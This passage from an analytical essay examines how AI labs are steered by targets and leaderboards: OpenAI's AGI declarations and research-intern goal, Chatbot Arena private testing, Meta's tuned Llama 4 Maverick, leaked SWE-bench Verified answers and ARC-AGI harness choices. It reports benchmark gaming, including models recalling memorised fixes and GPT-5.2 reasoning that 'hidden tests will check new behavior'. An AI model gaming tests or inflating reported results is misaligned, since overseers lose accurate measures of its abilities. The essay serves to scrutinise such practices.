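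However, the clause also gave OpenAI a motive to claim AGI, because a successful declaration would have ended obligations to Microsoft. Executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI through a coding agent, which suggests they noticed this motive. Removing the clause therefore made casual claims safer but a formal declaration less valuable. The Astra remark was casual, as one would expect if the contract change mattered. Huang's statement weakens the case that it did, because he used the same language even though the clause never bound Nvidia. But he may have been following Brockman's lead, and Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI.

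An obvious alternative explanation is that Astra was much better than earlier models. Brockman linked his view to the model, saying "I think it might be about this model". OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips, in its largest training run so far. Some results rose sharply. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, rose from 37.3 to 57.9 percent, and the score on a test of reading printed music for string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84.

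Other results barely changed. OpenAI's own table gives Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra's overall level of ability therefore probably didn't prompt the claim. Its large gains in using computers and solving unfamiliar puzzles are a more plausible reason, since both look like generality to someone watching a demonstration.

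The model's strength probably explains the timing of Brockman's statement better than the contract change does, because he pointed to Astra, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol after the clause stopped applying. But we can't tell from one statement after one contract change what he would have said with the clause still in force. Internal advice on using the term "AGI" from before and after April 2026 would be much better evidence.

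### How OpenAI set and graded its research-intern goal

OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern is a better test of whether a target can steer a lab, because it had a deadline. The Information reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. Altman described these at the time as internal goals, which suggests that OpenAI had chosen them before it announced them.

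In March 2026 OpenAI described the larger goal, an automated researcher, as its "North Star" for the next few years. Heaven's article in *MIT Technology Review* says that it would bring together work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The descriptions of both goals changed between the first announcement and September 6, when OpenAI declared the intern goal met:

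| Date | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Does research at the level of an intern | Does more advanced research |
| March 2026 | Takes on a few specific research problems by itself, including tasks that would take a person a few days | A fully automated team of agents that tackles large problems in many fields |
| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days | Works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment |

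There is only weak evidence that the change from "by itself" to "under human direction" made the goal easier to meet. "By itself" was Heaven's description in March, and Pachocki told him in the same interview that people should stay in charge and set the goals. The length of the tasks, a few days, didn't change. The original announcement was also too vague to tell whether any later wording is easier, since an intern might be someone who needs constant help or someone who finishes a small project alone.

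The 2028 goal changed more noticeably. In March, The Decoder described the goal as a system that could independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. By September, the stated aim was an AI researcher that helps people improve deep learning (the method behind current AI systems) and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). OpenAI may still hope to automate the other sciences, but if it judges itself in 2028 by the later wording, it will have a narrower goal to meet.

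The September announcement gives figures for how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total workdays than humans. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

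An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it achieves anything. If four agents each run for six hours, that counts as three agent-workdays. They may have done three days' useful work or made four failed attempts at the same idea. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same distinction between how much work OpenAI gives its agents and how many researchers they could replace.

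Success rates are closer to what the goal requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict it, but it makes that allowance very important. Four to eight hours is also well short of the "few days" in the definition. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier was uncertain about, and those may have been harder than the rest.

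OpenAI acknowledges several of these limits. It calls its measurements preliminary, expects the overall pace of research to lag behind them, and reports that agents still do very little high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments in 2026, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark to compare the figures with. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded its own work. Goodhart's warning about authorities that report on their own targets applies here, even if every number is correct.

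Heaven reports that OpenAI was moving resources to the automated researcher, which is better evidence that the goal changed what the company built than a slogan in a launch announcement. Teams working on agents, reasoning and interpretability could also have favoured projects that fitted together because they shared a deadline. But coding agents were already useful and profitable, and Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI told Heaven that people had become excited about automating longer research largely because of those agents' success. Anthropic was developing similar agents. OpenAI would probably have built much of the same technology without the October announcement, though perhaps on a different schedule.

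The deadline didn't override everything else. In July, less than two months before the deadline, OpenAI responded to a security incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

The effect on what OpenAI reported is easier to see. It had promised an intern by a certain month, so it had to publish something about whether it had one. To do so, it classified its agents' work using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and disclosed figures that labs don't usually release. OpenAI also says it is being open because it thinks companies should have to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI. It might have released similar data for that reason alone. But part of the September post assesses whether OpenAI met its October goal, and OpenAI wouldn't have written that part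 if it hadn't set the goal.

### How Moore's law coordinated an industry

The semiconductor industry has a longer record of treating a forecast as a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years. The forecast, by then known as Moore's law, roughly held for decades.

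MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that the trend persisted partly because engineers believed it would. His account of the ETA10 supercomputer shows how such a belief could determine a design. Its designer decided that the machine had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor to keep up with the progress expected across the industry. A chip specialist told him that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

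From the 1990s the industry turned such expectations into a formal plan. A chipmaker can't use smaller transistors until other companies supply machines that print finer patterns, as well as suitable chemicals and test equipment, all of which take years to develop. The semiconductor roadmap, first national and then international, listed the dimensions the industry would need by set dates and marked the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. A supplier could invest in a machine for a chip that didn't exist yet because it expected customers and other suppliers to be ready at about the same time. Companies also had a reason to try to beat the roadmap, because they knew their rivals had read it.

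The roadmap can't have created the trend, which was more than 25 years old by then. Smaller transistors also made chips cheaper and faster, so companies would have pursued them even without Moore's law. The best-supported claim is that a shared forecast helped separate companies coordinate their investments, which helped progress continue at a steady pace. Despite the forecast, the pace slowed as transistors became physically harder and more expensive to shrink, and the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in the mid-2010s.

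The measure changed too. Chipmakers named each generation after the size of a physical feature, but as transistor designs changed, names such as "7 nanometres" stopped matching any particular dimension. The numbers in the names kept shrinking on schedule because customers expected them to. However, engineers could still count the transistors in a given area, so if the names kept moving further from the actual chips, someone would eventually point out the difference.

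OpenAI's intern goal includes a date, as a roadmap should, but little of the technical detail a roadmap also needs. The goal may help OpenAI coordinate its own teams, but outside suppliers learn almost nothing from it about what to build. Outsiders also can't check progress the way they can by counting transistors on a chip, because the tasks, the agents and most of the records are inside OpenAI.

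### Should researchers aim for AGI at all?

In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argued against treating AGI as a guiding goal, a year before OpenAI's "North Star" appeared in the press. Their first objection is that the term creates an illusion of agreement. People who appear to share a goal may want quite different systems, and the common word hides choices that they ought to argue about. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, had a contract that depended on AGI, yet Altman and Nadella made it clear in a joint podcast in 2025 that they shared neither a definition nor a timeline.

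They also think the vagueness encourages bad science, because researchers can't properly test a claim about AGI without knowing what would count against it. Brockman's statement fits this criticism, and so do the AGI Society's many proposed tests, since a company could easily choose among them after seeing its results.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to what they call the "goal lottery". Research communities may adopt a goal because money, hardware or publicity happens to favour it, rather than because it is scientifically or socially worthwhile. Success at attracting investment then makes the goal look wiser than it is. They use the term "generality debt" for a related problem, in which developers use a system's supposed generality to put off difficult decisions about what it is for and how to test it. They also think the goal of AGI leaves too much decision-making to a small group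 of technologists, and they recommend pursuing several specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

Defenders of a shared goal can reply that it coordinates work. Without one, teams may build parts that don't fit together, and investors may hesitate to fund expensive computing centres whose uses are uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues would add that a vague goal should be defined precisely, because vagueness obscures how far current systems are from human abilities. Their ten-domain score makes some disagreements explicit. For example, anyone who objects to giving memory the same weight as mathematics can point to that choice and recalculate the score.

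Moore's law only partly supports this reply. The roadmap coordinated the chip industry because it specified what feature size suppliers should prepare for and when. "AGI" has no comparable specification, so engineers can't use the term to decide what to build next, though it may help attract investment. A precise definition could help, but Hendrycks and colleagues' score has apparently done little to redirect OpenAI since it became available in 2025. Coordination also carries a risk, because if every lab follows the same plan and the plan is wrong, no lab will be working on an alternative.

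The research-intern goal partly meets the critics' demand for specificity, because it specifies a type of work, a length of task and a date. It doesn't address their complaint about who chooses the goals, since OpenAI chose this one itself, although automated AI research could affect people far outside the company. Pachocki also seems uneasy about letting the labs set the pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend when OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

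## Do labs train and select models for leaderboards?

A company has less control over its newest model's leaderboard rank than over how it defines AGI or words a two-year goal, but it can still raise the model's score, mainly in four ways. Test questions or answers can leak into the training data, whether or not anyone intends it. Developers can train the model on tasks that resemble the test. They can try many versions of a model and publish only the best result. They can also tune the harness, for example by giving the model better tools.

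These routes affect users differently. Training on similar tasks changes the model and may make it better at real work. Picking the highest-scoring of several versions changes what users get only if the company releases that version. A new harness can raise the reported score without changing the model. Much of the best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, and SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs.

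### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a rating

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Visitors keep writing new questions, so there is no fixed answer key for a model to memorise.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also appears in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that:

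P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If model A has a strength of 2 and model B a strength of 1, A should win two thirds of their contests. If model C has a strength of 0.5, A should beat it 80 percent of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. The site's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. A tenfold difference in strength is worth 400 points, so A would lead B by about 120. A model with a 17-point lead would win only about 52 percent of the time.

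The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but the questions have changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of questions not in English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. They also found that the site had nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older questions. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of questions, retiring one model halfway through reordered the whole ranking. A model's rank can therefore change without its developer doing anything.

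### Testing many versions in private

Singh and colleagues analyzed two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving models from 42 providers. They mainly objected that some companies tested many unnamed versions before a launch and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and one from Reka, a start-up. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs.

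These counts are approximate because Singh and colleagues identified each model's maker by repeatedly asking the model, which could give a wrong answer. Meta was about to release Llama 4, so its count was probably higher than in an ordinary quarter. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating because one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this, but it is still a reason to read the site's reply closely.

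In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena does not dispute that it tested unreleased models privately, but denies that it favoured any company. It says it published a policy on such testing in March 2024 and let any company submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

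### How much does the best of 27 gain from luck?

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300. Votes vary by chance, so each measured rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one version has about a 2.3 percent chance of scoring above 1,320, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is about 46 percent. On average, the highest score is 1,320, which is 20 points above the true rating.

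| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, if one standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. LMArena objected that the two ranges overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence that the copies differed. That is correct, as one would expect of identical models, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

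The size of the advantage is more doubtful. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, and the best of 50 would gain about 14. Luck can move a model past several close rivals, but it is very unlikely to add 100 points.

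Versions of a model usually differ in quality too. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. If true ratings and random errors both have a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck, and the other half is a real difference in how much voters like its answers. LMArena considers private testing beneficial because it helps companies find their best models.

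The effect of luck on a rating also shrinks as more people vote. If chance has added 20 points to a model's rating and the site then collects as many fresh votes as before, the combined rating will be only about 10 points too high. With nine times as many fresh votes, the excess falls to about 2 points. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. That helps anyone who checks the leaderboard later, but not readers who saw only the launch announcement.

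Private testing may also influence which model a company releases. LMArena describes the service as a way for companies to learn "what to release publicly". Singh and colleagues argue that when several finished versions are about equally good overall, a company could choose the one with a clear lead on the leaderboard. Changes in the rankings may also reflect parallel testing. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took first place the next day. Google could hardly have developed a new model from scratch in a week. But the rankings can't show whether either company would have released something different without the leaderboard.

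### Training on the site's questions

Arena can also supply training material. A company that runs its own model receives every question that visitors put to it, while a company whose model runs on someone else's computers may get only a fraction of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. Some 7.3 percent of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A company that has one month's questions therefore has some of the next month's in advance, even though Arena has no fixed set of questions.

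To measure the possible advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps with different amounts of Arena data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the copy's answers with those of a small Meta model. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

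| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, even though Singh and colleagues made little effort to optimise the training. LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it couldn't show how real voters would respond. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard results and rankings on the site. However, a correlation across many existing models may not hold for models trained on this kind of question, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

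The researchers conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains did not carry over to other abilities. MMLU is a poor test of this, because a model can become much better at answering people's requests without learning more chemistry or law. A vote among users of another chat service would have been more informative. The experiment makes it quite plausible that training on Arena data can raise Arena scores, but it doesn't show how much of the rise reflects no real improvement, and it can't show whether Google or OpenAI used their data this way.

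### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta provides the clearest case of a company training for the leaderboard. On April 5, 2025, it released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted it with the LMArena score of a different model, "an experimental chat version", which ranked second with 1,417 points. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

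On April 8, LMArena responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests involving Meta's experimental model. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's answers were longer and more elaborately formatted than usual, and they frequently used emoticons.

LMArena's style control adjustment estimates how models would rank if length and formatting made no difference. With it, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, still far above 32nd. Meta's tuning may therefore have done more than make the answers longer and more heavily formatted. It could have made them friendlier in tone, which the adjustment might miss, or more useful.

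The score was real, and Meta used the word "experimental" both in its announcement and in the model's name on the site. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site had not specifically forbidden customised models. But Meta advertised one model with another model's result, and a reader could easily have assumed that the score belonged to the version Meta released. Some critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied this and said uneven results came from services that had not yet set the models up properly.

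Later that month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the two versions to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's published transcript, *Mark Zuckerberg*, he says it was "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. This is direct testimony that Meta trained a model for a leaderboard. It also suited Zuckerberg to say so, because Patel had just asked why the released model ranked so low, and a lack of tuning was a more flattering explanation than poor quality.

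If Zuckerberg was right, Arena influenced the version of Maverick that Meta used for publicity but not the version developers downloaded. But he also said that trying too hard to do well on such tests "has led us astray" and had not produced the assistant people used most. This suggests that benchmarks had influenced Meta's products at some point, though he did not say which ones or how. He said Meta would instead rely mainly on what users of its own assistant valued, a target that, unlike Arena's rankings, is not public.

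Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later made a broader accusation in an interview with the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 on coding and 80 on conversation. A table that takes the better score from each would show 80 on both, even though neither version achieves that.

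LeCun held a senior post at Meta, but he has said he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama, and he openly disagreed with the company's direction when he left. His account fits what LMArena disclosed about one benchmark, but his claims about the others are allegations, and he may not have seen the work himself.

He also told the newspaper that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The misleading results may not have been the only reason. The models also had serious weaknesses, and some managers might have lost their jobs even if the launch had been honest. On a test of understanding long stories, run by the fiction site Fiction.live, Maverick got 28.1 percent right with texts of 120,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with 90.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

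The episode changed the leaderboard's rules. Under a policy that Arena updated on April 30, 2026, a company that wants a score ready for a launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rules out a repeat of the Maverick substitution, but companies can still pick the best of many versions. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they may test several versions and receive the results privately.

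The two sides also disagree about whether tuning for votes is bad. LMArena told critics that if testing helps companies satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", as The Decoder reported. This defence depends on voters wanting the same things as people who use a chatbot every day, and in Zuckerberg's experience they often didn't. Visitors who compare two answers for a minute may reward charm and detail over the short, correct answer that someone with work to do may prefer.

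### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

A coding test ought to be harder to game than a vote, because voters can reward charm but software either works or doesn't. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a real report of a bug or missing feature that programmers have already dealt with, along with the code as it was before their fix, and has to write its own fix.

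The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that are hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their instructions were too vague or their tests too strict. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset as a more reliable test and linked it to the company's own assessments of how autonomously its models could work. Other labs adopted the subset, and scores on it became standard in launch announcements.

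On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and leaked answers. To look for faulty tests, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4 percent of those tasks.

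In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions don't give that name, so a programmer could solve the problem correctly and still fail by calling the function something else. In another, the original programmers fixed three faults at once. The instructions describe only one, but the tests check all three.

The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If they were all impossible without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could earn without it would be 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over the previous six months, so there was little room left below that limit. A score of 90 percent would have suggested that the model knew things the instructions hadn't told it. But OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might still pass a few by guessing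 well.

### What leaked, and did anyone mean it to?

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a popular web framework, had added such a setting in about version 4.1. If all 31 successes depended on this kind of recall, then recall added 6.2 points to the model's score.

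OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the instructions, the correct fix and the tests, and up to 15 rounds to get another model to reveal what it had memorized. A separate model judged how much the tested model had revealed and checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models OpenAI tested, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized some tasks in detail. Claude named the file that one fix had changed and quoted a comment from it word for word. Gemini reproduced another task's description and fix from only its identification number.

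Such recall is strong evidence that the models had seen this material, but weak evidence that anyone was trying to raise a score. The projects are public and popular, and labs train on public code because it teaches models to program. A human programmer who had used Django 4.1 might also have remembered `edit_only`. Leaked answers can inflate a score even when the benchmark has not influenced the lab.

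OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but it didn't publish an estimate of how many points this added to their scores. It nevertheless concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in practical programming. That conclusion goes further than its evidence, because the recent six-point rise could have partly reflected better programming. Measuring how much of it did would require testing the models on code that none of them had seen.

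A company that drops a benchmark may be hiding a poor result, so outside support for its reasons is useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs SWE-bench Verified itself and doesn't sell AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI also published examples that anyone can check, and it admitted that its own model had benefited from leaks. Its decision to drop the benchmark looks more like a response to these flaws than selective reporting.

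OpenAI replaced the score with results from SWE-bench Pro, another coding test that it says is imperfect. The same search found fewer and milder leaks in that test, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI also recommends tests that experts write privately, as they did for GDPval, its benchmark of office work. Such tests cost more, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions.

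### Tuning the harness

A lab can also raise a coding score without a leak or extra training, by changing the test set-up. Reiter (2025), a researcher who writes about AI evaluation, says that when Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, he got much lower results than OpenAI had reported. According to Reiter, OpenAI had altered the set-up in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but that made comparison with other companies' models meaningless. He concludes that OpenAI gamed the test.

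The gap alone doesn't prove that. OpenAI may have wanted to show what o1 could do with suitable tools, which is reasonable to tell customers who will also have good tools. Cuadron's harness may have suited other models better. It would be more useful to know how many harnesses OpenAI tried before choosing one, and whether it gave rival models the same help when comparing them.

Organisations with no model to promote also change scores this way. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so its earlier and later results aren't directly comparable. In April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that this raised Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, while Llama 4 Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. Neither model had changed, so Scout had apparently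 been losing several points under the old rule because of how it worded its answers.

### Practice tasks that imitate a benchmark

Even when a coding benchmark's answers are secret, a lab can train its model for the benchmark without using any of the benchmark's data. The method used to build SWE-bench works on any software project that has a record of a bug, its fix and some tests. A lab can make similar tasks from thousands of other projects, or buy them from an outside supplier, and reward its model whenever the tests pass.

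This sort of practice probably teaches real skill, since finding and fixing faults is much of what programmers do. It may also teach habits that help only on tests. While working on the Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote that "hidden tests will check new behavior", so it had learned how such exercises work, though possibly from text about SWE-bench rather than from practice.

A lab that buys coding tasks may be responding to customers who want better coding, so the purchase is weak evidence that a benchmark steered the lab. A supplier's claim that its tasks raise a particular score is also weak evidence, because the supplier wants to sell them. An order for tasks in a benchmark's format would be much more persuasive, as would written instructions telling staff or contractors to raise a ranking. OpenAI's disclosures about SWE-bench Verified include neither. Zuckerberg's remark about tuning Maverick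 comes closer, but it concerns Meta's own team, and he didn't say where the training data came from.

Without such documents, the best clue is whether the gains carry over to other programming work, such as designing a new program or reviewing someone else's code. If they do, the lab has probably made the model better at programming, whether or not it set out to raise the benchmark score.

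## Who decides what a test of general intelligence measures?

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its questions. With ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 test of how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar games, it objected to the software running the games rather than the games. It found that this software discarded its models' earlier reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent with one version of the software and 99.9 percent with another, so whoever chose the version strongly influenced how capable the model appeared.

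### A definition and three kinds of puzzle

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by how well it does any particular task. He published the first ARC-AGI puzzles with the proposal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he started with Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that needed enormous amounts of practice to do most paid work might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not this one.

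Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid contains green outlines, and in the second every area that the green encloses is yellow. People take about 30 seconds per task.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the format but made the rules harder. In one task, a key at the top pairs colours with shapes, and the solver has to notice that only the number of holes in a shape determines its colour. These tasks take people about five minutes.

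ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games that have no instructions or stated goal. In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player wins by copying a pattern in the top left corner, but has to discover this by experimenting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 quickly learned what the keys did but never worked out what to use them for, and scored zero.

### How the games are scored

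*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, scores each level by comparing the model's number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished that level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels can earn at most 40 percent for the game.

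The designers chose to square the ratio. Without squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50 percent. The paper argues that squaring separates nearly human play from clearly worse play, which it does, but it also makes weak models look weaker.

ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." ARC Prize gave each game to ten people and kept it only if at least two of them finished, so the human score of 100 percent means that every game is solvable, not that an ordinary person would get that score. Many testers failed or took longer than the baseline. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

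### What o3 had practised on

The best language model scores on the first ARC-AGI puzzles rose only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), described the system as "trained on the ARC-AGI-1 Public Training set". ARC Prize said in its announcement that OpenAI had used 75 percent of that set and had given no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training.

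OpenAI broke no rule by training o3 on those tasks, because ARC Prize publishes them to teach the format and tests models on others. But without a version of o3 that hadn't been trained on them, nobody could tell how much of the 75.7 percent score depended on that training.

The result made the benchmark famous. "Nearly everyone in tech has heard of it," ARC Prize (2025) wrote the following month. During 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models. ARC Prize wanted this kind of influence. When it launched the benchmark's second version that March, it wrote that the best benchmarks "actively inspire research and guide innovation" (ARC Prize, 2025).

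Labs may prepare for the tests they care about. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. Its instructions contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model matched the numbers to the colours ARC uses for them. This is strong evidence that Google's training data contained ARC puzzles but, as with the leaked coding fixes, weak evidence that Google included them deliberately. ARC Prize couldn't determine whether the overfitting was accidental.

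Labs can also train models on imitations of the test's puzzles, as they can with coding tests. A model can even invent the puzzles itself, then train on its successful attempts, perhaps millions of times. To make this less useful, ARC-AGI-3's designers published only 25 games and made the private ones different. There are 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, which requires sending the games to the model makers' servers, and another 55 private games for ARC Prize's competition.

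### The rule against harnesses

*ARC-AGI-3* originally ruled out harnesses on the official leaderboard. Every model would get the same short instructions and no tools, because a score obtained with a clever harness could reflect the intelligence of the person who built it. To test this concern, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game made no difference on another, where the model scored 0 with and without it.

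Some software always has to pass the game to the model and decide how much of the earlier play to include. ARC Prize had kept this software simple, but that didn't make it neutral. By the time Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5 percent, ARC Prize had also changed the software by rewording its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

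### OpenAI tests the test

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. The score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI published its explanation on July 29 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

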